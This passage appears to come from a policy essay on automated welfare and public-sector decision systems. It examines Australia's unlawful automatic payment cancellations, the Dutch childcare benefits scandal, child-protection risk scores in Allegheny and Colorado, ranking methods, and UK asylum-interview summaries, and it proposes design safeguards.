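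The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, documented warnings from inside the government. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that this use of averaging did not fit the social security legislation. Frontline staff also told managers that debts were wrong, and one compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, took her concerns to the head of her department in 2017. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The following year it announced refunds for about 470,000 debts.

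The commission concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes this conclusion in an investigation of another Australian welfare system. That system's software had matched the wording of the law until Parliament changed it.

### One word in an Australian statute

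Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or otherwise break the conditions of their benefit. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy. Another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Outside organisations called employment services providers set most people's tasks and report failures.

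A person who fails to do a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits the provider checks whether the tasks are realistic, and after five Services Australia does the same. If Services Australia finds the person capable of the tasks, they enter the "Penalty Zone". There they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, they lose the benefit and must wait four weeks before applying again.

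An official at Services Australia looked into each failure in the Penalty Zone and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure, and on the third one the software immediately cancelled the payment. Until 2022 the law provided that the agency "must" impose the penalty in these circumstances, so the automatic step added nothing to the official's decision.

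On 8 April 2022, the wording of the law changed from "must" to "may", so officials no longer had to impose a penalty. The reason given in the official explanation of the bill was that a penalty might have no practical effect or might not be appropriate, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. After finding that someone had no reasonable excuse, officials now also had to decide whether that person should lose the payment. But nobody added this second decision to the software or the procedures, and recording the failure still cancelled the payment. An official who thought this too harsh could presumably prevent it only by accepting an excuse they didn't believe.

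According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second of the two reports, the system had unlawfully cancelled 985 payments to 964 people by 4 July 2024, when DEWR stopped these cancellations. Over roughly the same period, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27 percent of them after talking to the job seeker. Its officials evidently did disagree with providers when the process required their judgment. The process required them to assess job seekers' excuses, but never whether the penalty was appropriate.

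### How two agencies missed the change

DEWR had intended the amendment to support its existing practice and told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had planned no change to its processes. Its policy team assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording, and did not consider how it would affect automated cancellations.

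Services Australia nearly caught the problem. On 23 April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must", and said it was "critically important" to meet about this and other questions. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and Services Australia apparently raised no further concerns. The bill went to Parliament a month later.

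Quality checks didn't catch the problem either. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, but could not show that anyone had compared the software with the statute. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its decisions, but assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. In control theory terms, both agencies' process models contained the old law.

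The software was only partly to blame. If officials had cancelled payments by hand, most of them would probably have carried on as before, because their instructions hadn't changed. But some might have read the new section, or hesitated over a particular case and asked a lawyer, and the software left no room for that.

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July, without a public announcement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that DEWR should have acted once it had the March draft, and that it appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers.

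Another 45 people automatically lost their payments after the head of the department had decided to pause cancellations. Their payments were cancelled under a separate power, which covers people who don't get back in touch with their provider within four weeks, and DEWR didn't pause that power until 24 September 2024. In February 2025, Services Australia was apparently still sending letters that threatened people with the cancellations DEWR had stopped the previous July.

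### Who lost money, and what the agencies did about it

First Nations people made up 46 percent of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, but on average 16 percent of people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Nearly a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. An official free to decide might well have taken these circumstances into account.

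DEWR reviewed the cancellations and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received A$872,964 in total, or about A$1,445 each. If DEWR applied this criterion correctly, asking the missing question would have changed the result for about two thirds of the people affected.

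The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair. DEWR's records didn't contain enough information about 361 people, so it invited them to supply more, in some cases about events three years earlier. Only 54 did, and 37 of them succeeded. As in Robodebt, recipients had to find old evidence because of the government's error.

The count of 964 people also covers only one of the system's powers. Economic Justice Australia, a legal advocacy organisation, estimates that the government unlawfully cancelled payments to about 310,000 people between 2020 and 2024, according to the Australian news site The Point (2026).

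DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the first report, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. In the second report, the Ombudsman's office recommended that the agencies review a default in the system, which immediately suspends the payment of anyone in the Penalty Zone who fails to do a task. People in the other zones get five business days to respond, and the office ideally wanted everyone to have that time. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying it was a policy matter for DEWR. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations as far as they concerned it.

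In December 2025 the government announced funding for human decision-makers. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) says they will consider a person's circumstances, such as domestic violence or the risk of homelessness, before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment. The Point reported the funding as A$44 million, which also covers system repairs and some compensation. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, objected that more staff at Services Australia would make no difference to people whose payments the providers suspended. Suspensions do affect far more people than financial penalties. In 2023–24, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people, of whom 6,895 received a financial penalty.

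DEWR is bringing the paused powers back in stages. It says payment cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks resumed on 26 October 2026. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in a single year before the pause. Cancellations for persistent failures, which were at issue in the 964 cases, remain on hold until the new human safeguards are in place. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, expected this in the first quarter of 2027, almost five years after the law changed.

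### Softening a rule that is already in code

A limit written into software, unlike a clerk's habit, can be loosened only by redesigning the software. Someone has to notice the problem, find the money to fix it, and then rewrite, test and release the code.

Dedyaev gives an extreme example from Michigan, where a system called MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The state switched it on with one administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev blames this partly on what governments can measure. An agency can count the money it recovers and put the figure in its next budget, but it can hardly count the crises that a more generous rule prevents. This explanation is plausible, though Dedyaev's study covers only six American systems. One of them, a Los Angeles County programme that predicts who is likely to become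 homeless, deliberately leaves the government to bear the consequences of errors, so these systems don't inevitably become harsher.

Fixing software can also introduce new errors. DEWR found two early errors in its system that kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long. The fixes caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. An official who makes an exception for one person runs no comparable risk of harming others. In a separate error, the software counted people's four-week reconnection period from the wrong date, so they lost two days. For DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the consulting firm Deloitte spent about six months examining the system. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte found it increasingly unstable and could not give assurance about the integrity of its decisions.

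On the other hand, software can be easier to correct than staff habits when a rule is wrong for everybody. An agency with several thousand clerks has to retrain them, and some will carry on as before, while a corrected program applies the new rule to every case from the next day. But the agency has to know which part of the code to change, and the Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues studied could no longer separate their decision rules from the rest of the process.

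### Which rules suit software

There are still strong reasons to encode rules. Software gives the same answer to the same facts every time, and it can pay a straightforward claim without making the applicant wait for a clerk. An agency can also run an encoded rule on thousands of old cases before launch to see whom it would refuse, but it can't test an official's prejudices this way.

Encoding rules in software can also protect people from wrong penalties. When a provider reports a failure, Services Australia's computers check the date of the failure against the person's record. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the system rejects the report if the person had an exemption that day. This rule suits software well because an exemption either covers a date or it doesn't.

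A rule is generally a good candidate for automation if lawyers agree on what it means and the agency has the facts it needs for the relevant period. Nina's case met only the first condition. The formula for reducing her benefit was clear, and software could have applied it correctly to her fortnightly earnings, but the agency had only an annual total.

| Rule | Suited to software? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
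| A failure does not count if the person had an exemption that day | Yes | The record settles it |
| Each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents | Yes, with fortnightly earnings | Clear formula, but an annual total gives wrong results |
| The agency may cancel the payment after the third failure | Only the counting | An official has to decide whether to cancel |
| The person had no reasonable excuse | No | The facts usually come out in conversation |

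Some evidence supports the last row. When Services Australia rejected reported failures in the Penalty Zone, the reason was a medical condition in 21 percent of cases. In another 21 percent, the person had mixed up the requirement, for example by doing the right thing on the wrong date. A further 10 percent involved a major personal crisis. An agency may not have such facts in a database until someone asks.

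Officials might not have to handle every case under a rule that contains "may". A city could let software approve applications below the limit and send only the likely refusals to Anna. The software would sometimes pay people who aren't entitled, but it could never refuse anyone by itself. This suits a benefit where a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful payment, but is less suitable for a large business subsidy.

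Automating discretion itself is legally risky. Australian courts have not settled whether a human must make every discretionary decision, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies not to automate these decisions until they have independent external legal advice.

### Checks before and after launch

A lawyer should sign off each encoded rule separately. To make this possible, the agency needs a register that puts the section of the statute next to the rule as the software applies it, including the threshold, the data source and the default. Business-rule software such as the Dutch tool Avola can help keep these rules readable. The lawyer also has to see what happens after an official presses a button. DEWR's lawyers worked on the wording of the amendment without considering its effect on automatic cancellations. According to Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax and transfer policy site, Deloitte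 later had to investigate whether anyone could trace the coded rules back to law and policy. Tracing them is much easier if the agency starts the register when coding begins.

The agency should also list every discretion that the software removes. To find them, staff can mark words such as "may", "reasonable", "appropriate" and "special" in the statute, then look for the step at which a person applies each one. If there is no such step, the discretion goes on the list. For the painter's rent assistance, the list would include the choice whether to refuse someone over the limit and the exception for special circumstances. It should also include results that officials can see but not change, an issue raised about Australia's home-care assessments. A senior manager then has to approve each entry or restore the discretion. Under this rule, the team that postponed "special circumstances" to a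 later version would have needed approval to do so.

Finally, a change in the law should trigger a review of the rules that depend on it. Under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance, agencies should test a system against the legislation whenever they modify it, and keep monitoring its decisions throughout its life. In the Australian case, the law changed but the software didn't, so a requirement to test after modifications would not have triggered a test. With a register, an analyst could have searched for the amended section in 2022, found the automatic cancellation and asked a lawyer whether it was compatible with "may". The review is needed even if the drafters expect no effect on existing processes, since DEWR expected none in this case. Court rulings that change the meaning of a section should trigger a review too.

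The reviewer needs the authority to stop an encoded rule while lawyers are still debating it, and before launch, developers should test that the rule can be switched off. Otherwise people can keep losing payments while the agency waits for final legal advice.

According to Duggan, DEWR and Services Australia have since adopted a protocol on who consults whom when legislation changes. A review duty also needs a deadline. The 2022 act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with safeguards for the use of technology in employment services, but set no date. In late October 2026, DEWR was still considering public comments on a draft.

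## Choosing the data, the codes and the cases that reach an operator

The painter was unlucky, but at least his file reached Anna. If her office had let the software settle most refusals and sent her only the cases with a high risk score, she might never have seen it, and nobody would have questioned his refusal.

Three choices determine which cases reach an operator and what the files contain. The agency chooses what to record about people and which codes to use. If it uses a predictive model, it chooses what the model predicts, which is usually a proxy drawn from its records, as when the American health-care model used past costs as a proxy for illness. It also chooses which cases to flag or rank for attention. All three choices went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved thousands of false fraud accusations.

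### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch benefits office, Toeslagen, was then part of the tax administration. It pays people monthly advances towards childcare, rent and other costs, based on their expected income and costs. After the year ends, it calculates the final amount, and anyone who received too much has to repay the difference. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, the law was so strict that a small mistake could lead to a large repayment.

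*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) analyses the scandal with STPA, a method based on Leveson's accident model. It finds three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other fields: several divisions controlled the same information without coordinating, a monitoring list amplified its own effects, and debt collectors misunderstood a tick box.

They rely heavily on PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), a consulting firm's study of FSV, the tax administration's database of fraud signals. Toeslagen registered 9,084 people in FSV between 2014 and 2019. PwC examined 450 of their files and extrapolated, so many of its figures are estimates.

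### One database, several meanings

A signal was a note that something might be wrong, such as a tip from a former partner. Three divisions of the tax administration entered signals in FSV without common instructions for doing so. Staff at Toeslagen entered a signal only after judging it worth investigating. The divisions for private taxpayers and small businesses entered signals immediately and assessed them later. If they decided a signal was not worth investigating, they marked it "closed", but colleagues could still see it. An entry could therefore mean that staff had judged the signal worth investigating or that nobody had assessed it yet.

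FSV had grown out of a system for small-business taxes and had no category for benefit fraud, so Toeslagen's staff filed suspected cases under "tax return fraud". They used "information request", a category intended for enquiries from other public bodies, for almost everything else. In one of PwC's examples, a person phoned to ask how long the review of his documents would take, because he was running into financial trouble. Other entries were objections and reports of identity theft. Toeslagen put roughly 200 people on its monitoring list based on such entries.

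| Entry in FSV | What it could mean to the person entering it | How a colleague could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Any signal | Worth investigating (Toeslagen) or not yet assessed (other divisions) | There are grounds for suspicion |
| "Information request" | A citizen's question, objection or report of identity theft | Another public body wants information |
| "Fraud" tick | Suspected fraud, though staff sometimes ticked it for people who were entitled to their benefit | This person is a fraudster |
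| "1x1" tick | Possible fraud, still to be assessed | Proven fraud |

In the early years about 4,500 employees could read FSV. It kept no log of who viewed, changed or exported an entry, and PwC had to combine about ten systems to reconstruct one person's file. Staff had found that about 5,800 people received a benefit unlawfully, but in roughly 4,000 of these cases the file contained no report explaining why. FSV therefore failed to meet the observation condition, one of the four conditions for control, because a caseworker who came across a signal often couldn't find out who had set it, what evidence there was or whether anyone had already dealt with it.

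### A list that was hard to leave

Toeslagen put 4,343 of the 9,084 people on its monitoring list. Software normally processed a new application or a change almost immediately, but for people on the list an official had to check each one by hand. These checks took more than 30 days for 3,849 people, and more than a year for 308. On average, people stayed on the list for 4.8 years.

The longer people were on the list, the more likely they were to look suspicious. Suppose two mothers each report three changes a year, with a 5 percent chance of a mistake in each report. One is on the list, so officials check about 14 of her reports over 4.8 years. The chance that they find at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. Nobody checks the other mother's reports, so her record stays clean even though she is just as likely to make mistakes.

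Enbergs and colleagues add that until 2019 the tax administration also used data from the list to train and test its risk models, so the first mother's mistakes could become examples of what a risky applicant looks like. PwC reports that, as far as anyone knew in 2021, FSV itself did not supply data to Toeslagen's risk model. Both statements can be true because the list was separate from FSV. In that case, a signal would have influenced the model only indirectly.

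The condition of action failed here because approving an application didn't necessarily get the applicant off the list. Staff found that about 1,200 of the people in FSV had received their benefits lawfully, but about 400 of those 1,200 stayed on the list.

### The box that debt collectors misread

People who had to repay a benefit could normally spread the debt over 24 months. If they couldn't afford this, they could ask for a personal plan based on their means. After 24 months on this plan, the tax administration stopped pursuing the remaining debt, although it could deduct money from their benefits for three more years. It could refuse a personal plan to people who had incurred the debt intentionally or through gross negligence.

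This could make a large difference to what a debtor pays. In an invented example, a cleaner owes €12,000. The standard two-year plan costs her €500 a month, which she can't afford. On a personal plan she might pay €80 a month, or €1,920 over the same two years.

Staff had ticked a box called "1x1" for 4,108 of the people in FSV. According to Enbergs and colleagues, the tick indicated that a person needed further assessment. The national debt collection centre took it as proof of fraud. From 2017 the collectors were supposed to ask Toeslagen whether a person was to blame for the debt, but because of their workload they sometimes just looked for the tick. PwC estimates that about 1,000 people with the tick failed to get a personal plan or a voluntary debt settlement, but it couldn't fully establish that the tick was the reason.

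The collectors could see the tick and had the power to act on it, but their process model was wrong. A one-line definition next to the box might have corrected it.

Better codes would not have prevented the whole scandal. PwC blamed the unpredictable way Toeslagen handled signals, and did not consider FSV the root cause. Essentially identical files went through dozens of different procedures. In about 250 cases, staff stopped a benefit on the day they entered the signal, although nobody had investigated it.

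### Predicting mistakes and looking for fraud

From April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen also used a model to select applications for rent and childcare benefits for manual checks. Developers trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and every month it scored each new application or change between 0 and 1. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the possible indicators from experience, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. The indicators included income, the distance between home and daycare and, until 2019, whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

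The model predicted mistakes, but the politicians who wanted tougher checks were worried about fraud. In April 2013, it emerged that a group of Bulgarians was claiming benefits on a large scale with false addresses. A mistake is weak evidence of fraud, since a parent can make one without intending to cheat, for example by reporting a pay rise too late. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials using the model confused the risk of incorrect applications with the risk of fraudulent ones. The benefits office quotes this finding in its own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

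This confusion affected the goal condition. An official looking for mistakes may well phone the applicant and help her correct the form, but one looking for fraudsters has less reason to.

Staff also used the scores for purposes that had little to do with mistakes. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) found that they used them in files on suspected organised fraud and to select addresses for joint projects with other public bodies. Staff chose 107 addresses partly because of the scores, and investigations led to a change in benefits at about a tenth of them. About two thirds of the applications that Toeslagen checked because of a high score ended in a lower benefit. These were different kinds of investigation, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an agency should test a score again before using it for something new. In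 December 2021 the government told parliament that there was no such wider use. It had to correct this four months later, in a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2022).

Even the label "incorrect" was doubtful. In its letter, the finance ministry admits that staff wrongly corrected benefits when applicants didn't send documents or when Toeslagen failed to record them properly. Toeslagen's 2024 study covered 600 childcare applications that the model had selected. Staff had asked for documents in 448 of these cases and received no reply, or only an incomplete one, in 221. They sent a reminder in just 71. Toeslagen chose the sample to include every type of outcome, so the proportions may differ among all selected cases. Developers used the checked cases as new training examples, so the model presumably learned in part to recognise people who don't answer official letters.

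Retraining could also correct the model. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, nationality had less and less influence over the years, because the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Staff had also checked some randomly selected applications. So a feedback loop doesn't have to keep reinforcing a model's errors, as long as officials check enough cases and record when they find nothing wrong. But retraining adds no information about people whom nobody checks.

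### Cases that never arrive

Operators can correct only the cases that reach them. Toeslagen staff examined more than 90,000 applications because of a high score, and these checks led to a higher benefit for about 6 percent of them, or more than 5,000. Other applicants had presumably also claimed too little, but no official opened their files because their scores were low. More than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2.

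The officials who checked the cases knew neither the score nor why a case had been selected. Hiding a score has advantages, but because these officials didn't see the reasons, they couldn't tell the developers when one made no sense. In its letter, the ministry lists better feedback between data specialists and the staff who check cases as a lesson for future models.

Selection by software is now common in other governments too. *Bureaucratic Silences*, a study of Canada's federal AI register, covered all 409 systems that the government disclosed in November 2025, about 86 percent of which are for government employees. The study concludes that tools which flag cases "decide what deserves attention" without determining outcomes. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, ranks possible matches and raises security flags. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system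 in the register. The register contains almost no information about how officers review the results.

Another Canadian tool identifies employment insurance cases in which a recalculation would make no difference. This can save a lot of work. But if the tool wrongly leads staff to skip a case, the claimant misses out on money and the office is unlikely to notice.

The Canadian study used only the register, so officers may have good review procedures that the register doesn't mention. The register also doesn't list Chinook, at least not under that name, although immigration officials use the tool to process visa and permit applications.

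Cases can be selected without a trained model. Toeslagen also picked childcare cases simply because the benefit was high, assuming that large amounts carried a greater risk of mistakes. *Addressing discrimination in algorithmic profiling* (Haitsma, 2025) studies how two Dutch social security agencies deal with the risk of discrimination and argues that their safeguards should cover simple selection rules as well as trained models.

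### Ranking when staff are scarce

The case for ranking is still good. Suppose an office receives 100,000 applications, one in twenty of which contains a mistake, and has enough staff to check 1,000. It would find about 50 mistakes by choosing applications at random, but about 670 if it ranked them and did as well as Toeslagen, where two thirds of the checks led to a lower benefit. PwC concludes that Toeslagen's checks saved more than 60,000 people from having to repay money later. That number is probably too high, since some of the corrections only reflected missing documents, but even half as many would be a considerable gain.

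The 2024 study by Toeslagen also found no sign that staff treated applicants selected by the model more harshly than other people they checked. Staff phoned the applicant, or someone like a landlord or childcare provider, in 140 of 1,200 cases selected by the model, compared with 83 of 1,200 other cases. But Toeslagen had classed the other cases as high-risk too, and one of the two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable. The study therefore gives some evidence that the model's selection was no worse for people than other kinds of selection, but it can't establish how they would have fared without any selection.

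When an agency ranks people for help, it also has to decide how much the ranking should count. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two methods. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the first group before moving to the next. If too few places remain for a whole group, each member has the same chance of getting one, equal to the number of places left divided by the size of the group. Under weighted shares, each group gets a fixed part of the budget.

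Suppose a city has 120 homes for three groups of 100 people, and the weighted shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent.

| Group | Chance under strict ranking | Chance under weighted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | 100% | 60% |
| Medium need | 20% | 36% |
| Least need | 0% | 24% |

If ten more people join the top group, strict ranking leaves only ten homes for the middle group, whose chance of getting one falls from 20 to 10 percent although nothing about them has changed. Under weighted shares, only the top group's chance falls, from 60 to about 55 percent.

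Moon and Guha use shelter data from a large North American city to calculate what happens if families take priority over single adults. With enough housing for 5 percent of the shelter population, absolute priority for families gives refugees a 5.5 percent chance of getting a home and everyone else a 4.4 percent chance. A policymaker may consider this gap of about one percentage point negligible, but someone waiting for a home may notice that refugees have a 26 percent better chance. If families instead get 70 percent of the homes, the relative gap shrinks to 13 percent.

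The smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. If families do need housing more urgently, weighted shares give some homes to people who need them less, and Moon and Guha say their weights are arbitrary. They don't reject ranking, and they acknowledge that a lottery may be ethically unacceptable when some people's needs are far more acute. Their warning about efficiency is more convincing. A government that introduces a ranking tool while cutting the budget may think it is using its money more efficiently, but when very little is left to allocate, a person's chance of getting help depends almost entirely on the ranking.

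A similar cut-off applied at Toeslagen, but a high rank there led to a check and a delayed payment. Toeslagen based the number of checks on how many staff were available, so the same application might go through in a month with few staff but be held for a check in a month with many. Toeslagen hasn't abandoned ranking, and in May 2025 the state secretary, Palmen-Schlangen (2025), wrote to parliament about a successor model for rent benefit before its definitive introduction.

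### What to settle at this stage

Each code needs a definition that accompanies it in every system where it appears. The definition of "1x1" could have been "Possible fraud, not yet assessed. Not a ground for refusing a payment plan." The second sentence is needed because staff in another division may know what a code means and still use it for the wrong purpose. A risk score also needs a definition, such as "predicts mistakes in rent and childcare applications, not tested for fraud".

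The system should also record who set a code, when and on what evidence, and log every later change, so that a collector with doubts knows whom to call. Some officials may be reluctant to enter a vague suspicion under their own name, and the agency could lose a few useful tips. That loss seems acceptable, given the harm a vague suspicion could cause someone in FSV.

Every code that marks a person as a risk should have an expiry date. The code might lapse after a year unless an official renews it and gives a reason, and it should lapse immediately when an investigation clears the person. Toeslagen deleted the signals of only 21 of the 9,084 people. Expiry only works if other systems look up the current code instead of storing their own copy. PwC found more than 25 local copies of FSV data on a shared drive that Toeslagen said it had already cleaned.

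The agency should regularly check a random sample of the cases that its software did not flag. If the software leaves 100,000 applications unflagged and the agency finds mistakes in 6 of a sample of 300, it can estimate that about 2,000 of the 100,000 contain a mistake, with a plausible range of roughly 700 to 4,300. Even if the sample contains no mistakes, there could still be up to about 1,000 among the unflagged applications. The agency should keep paying people in the sample during the check, since it has no reason to suspect them. It can mix their files with the flagged ones without telling caseworkers which is which, so that both get the same scrutiny. Caseworkers should look for benefits that are too low as well as too high.

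## Designing what the operator sees

Suppose the painter's file reaches Anna with every code in order. She can catch the mistake only if her screen shows something she can check, and "refused: income above limit" doesn't. The screen's designer decides whether she gets reasons along with the result, whether she reads the original documents or a summary, whether she sees the output before forming her own view, and whether the software displays a confidence level.

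The simplest design shows the official only a number. Much of the evidence about this design comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff saw wrong scores because of a software fault.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The worker can look up hundreds of items about the family in the county's records, but can't easily review them systematically for every call. The tool condensed these records into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimated how likely the county was to place each child outside the home, and another estimated how likely a new report was. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family, without an explanation.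 If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also displayed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

It later emerged that some live database queries had returned zeros for families who did have a record. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to find out whether workers had followed the wrong scores, which nobody could ethically have tested by introducing errors on purpose. They recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

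| What the worker saw | What the tool should have displayed | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" (all cases) | The label in most cases, but not all | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" (wrong cases only) | No such label | 57% |

Workers investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but their choices matched its scores more closely afterwards. Among reports that deserved the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

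The officials were very good at noticing scores that were too low. When a report should have been labeled "mandatory", they investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and clearly noticed them only at the top of the scale. Even there, they investigated 57 percent of the families wrongly labeled "mandatory".

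Agreeing with the recalculated score doesn't prove a worker was right, because that score can be wrong too. The investigations provide a second check. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15 percent of the others. This check isn't fully independent, since the investigators belong to the same child-protection system and may share the call workers' assumptions.

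De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still open the original records, where the family's history was correct. The workers had also heard the call and had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. The study didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered. A worker hired after 2016, who had never screened a report without a score, might have done worse.

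All this concerns the tool's first version, which ran until November 2018. According to Allegheny County (2019), the version that replaced it differs in its predictors, modelling method and rules for use. In October 2026 the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use.

### What the workers knew

Kawakami and colleagues later asked Allegheny's call workers how they used the score. In the study, published in 2022, workers said they relied on information about the family and the call that the model didn't have. They also knew that the model estimated what might happen over the next two years, while they had to decide whether a child was in danger now.

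Cheng and colleagues, also in 2022, combined interviews with data on four years of decisions. They calculated that if the county had followed the tool alone, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20 percent. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) repeated the calculation with updated county data and reached the same main conclusion. The comparison is hypothetical because the county never let the tool decide alone, and a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean that the workers chose the right families.

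In *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, Saxena (2023) found similar limits at an agency in Milwaukee. Caseworkers' notes described relationships, conflicts and obstacles within the child-welfare system itself, which are hard to turn into numbers. A family's risks also rise and fall during a case, so a score from a single moment soon goes out of date.

The strongest evidence for a bare score is a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills (2025), *Better Together?*, which covered 4,681 cases at a child-protection agency in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers at the agency meet to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20, and they did so in at least 73 percent of decisions. Children in these families later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control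 group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

The teams' notes suggest that they got this result because the score saved them from piecing together the family's history, so they talked more about what had changed. They also knew which data went into the score. The result did not come from investigating the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills conclude that a simpler tool may help more than a more sophisticated one. But their trial compared a score with no score, so it doesn't show whether adding reasons for the score would have helped or got in the way.

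### Reasons that an official can check

Showing reasons on the screen might have exposed the fault in Allegheny. If the screen had displayed "previous reports: 0", a worker who remembered the family would have known something was wrong. But De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a neat list of reasons might also have led workers not to open the records, and they would then have missed the errors they did catch. They also cite a study of Facebook's news feed, in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but didn't help them judge whether its output was correct.

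An explanation helps an official find an error if it contains something she can compare with another source. Anna's screen could offer any of these:

- "Your client's income is above the limit for this benefit." This only repeats the result.
- "The system considered income, household size and rent." This sounds thorough, but gives her nothing to compare.
- "Taxable income last year: €31,200. Source: tax authority. Limit: €24,000. Changes since January: not considered." She knows about the bankrupt customer, so she can see at once what has gone wrong.

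The last few words may be the most useful, because they show her where her own knowledge counts for more than the software's output. A child-protection score could come with a similar note, such as "based on county records, does not include today's call".

Asking staff whether they like an explanation won't reveal which kind it is. Suppose an office tries three screens on 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, with these invented results:

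| Screen | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 85 | 60 | 125 |
| Result with a general reason | 95 | 75 | 120 |
| Result with facts to check | 88 | 35 | 153 |

Officials accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, when the screen shows a general reason, so they make slightly worse decisions than they do with no reason. An agency that measured only trust or agreement would choose the screen with the general reason.

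Facts take time to read, so it makes sense to display only the few values that determined the result, each with its date and a link to the original record.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

In the UK, the transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for asylum, has tested a tool that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to condense transcripts into short summaries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty officials used the summaries in one phase and 45 in the other, and each phase had a comparison group of 15 officials.

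Officials with a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a survey answered by just 26 users, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23 percent (about six people) were not fully confident in it. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a less favourable report by another news outlet, Context, that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information.

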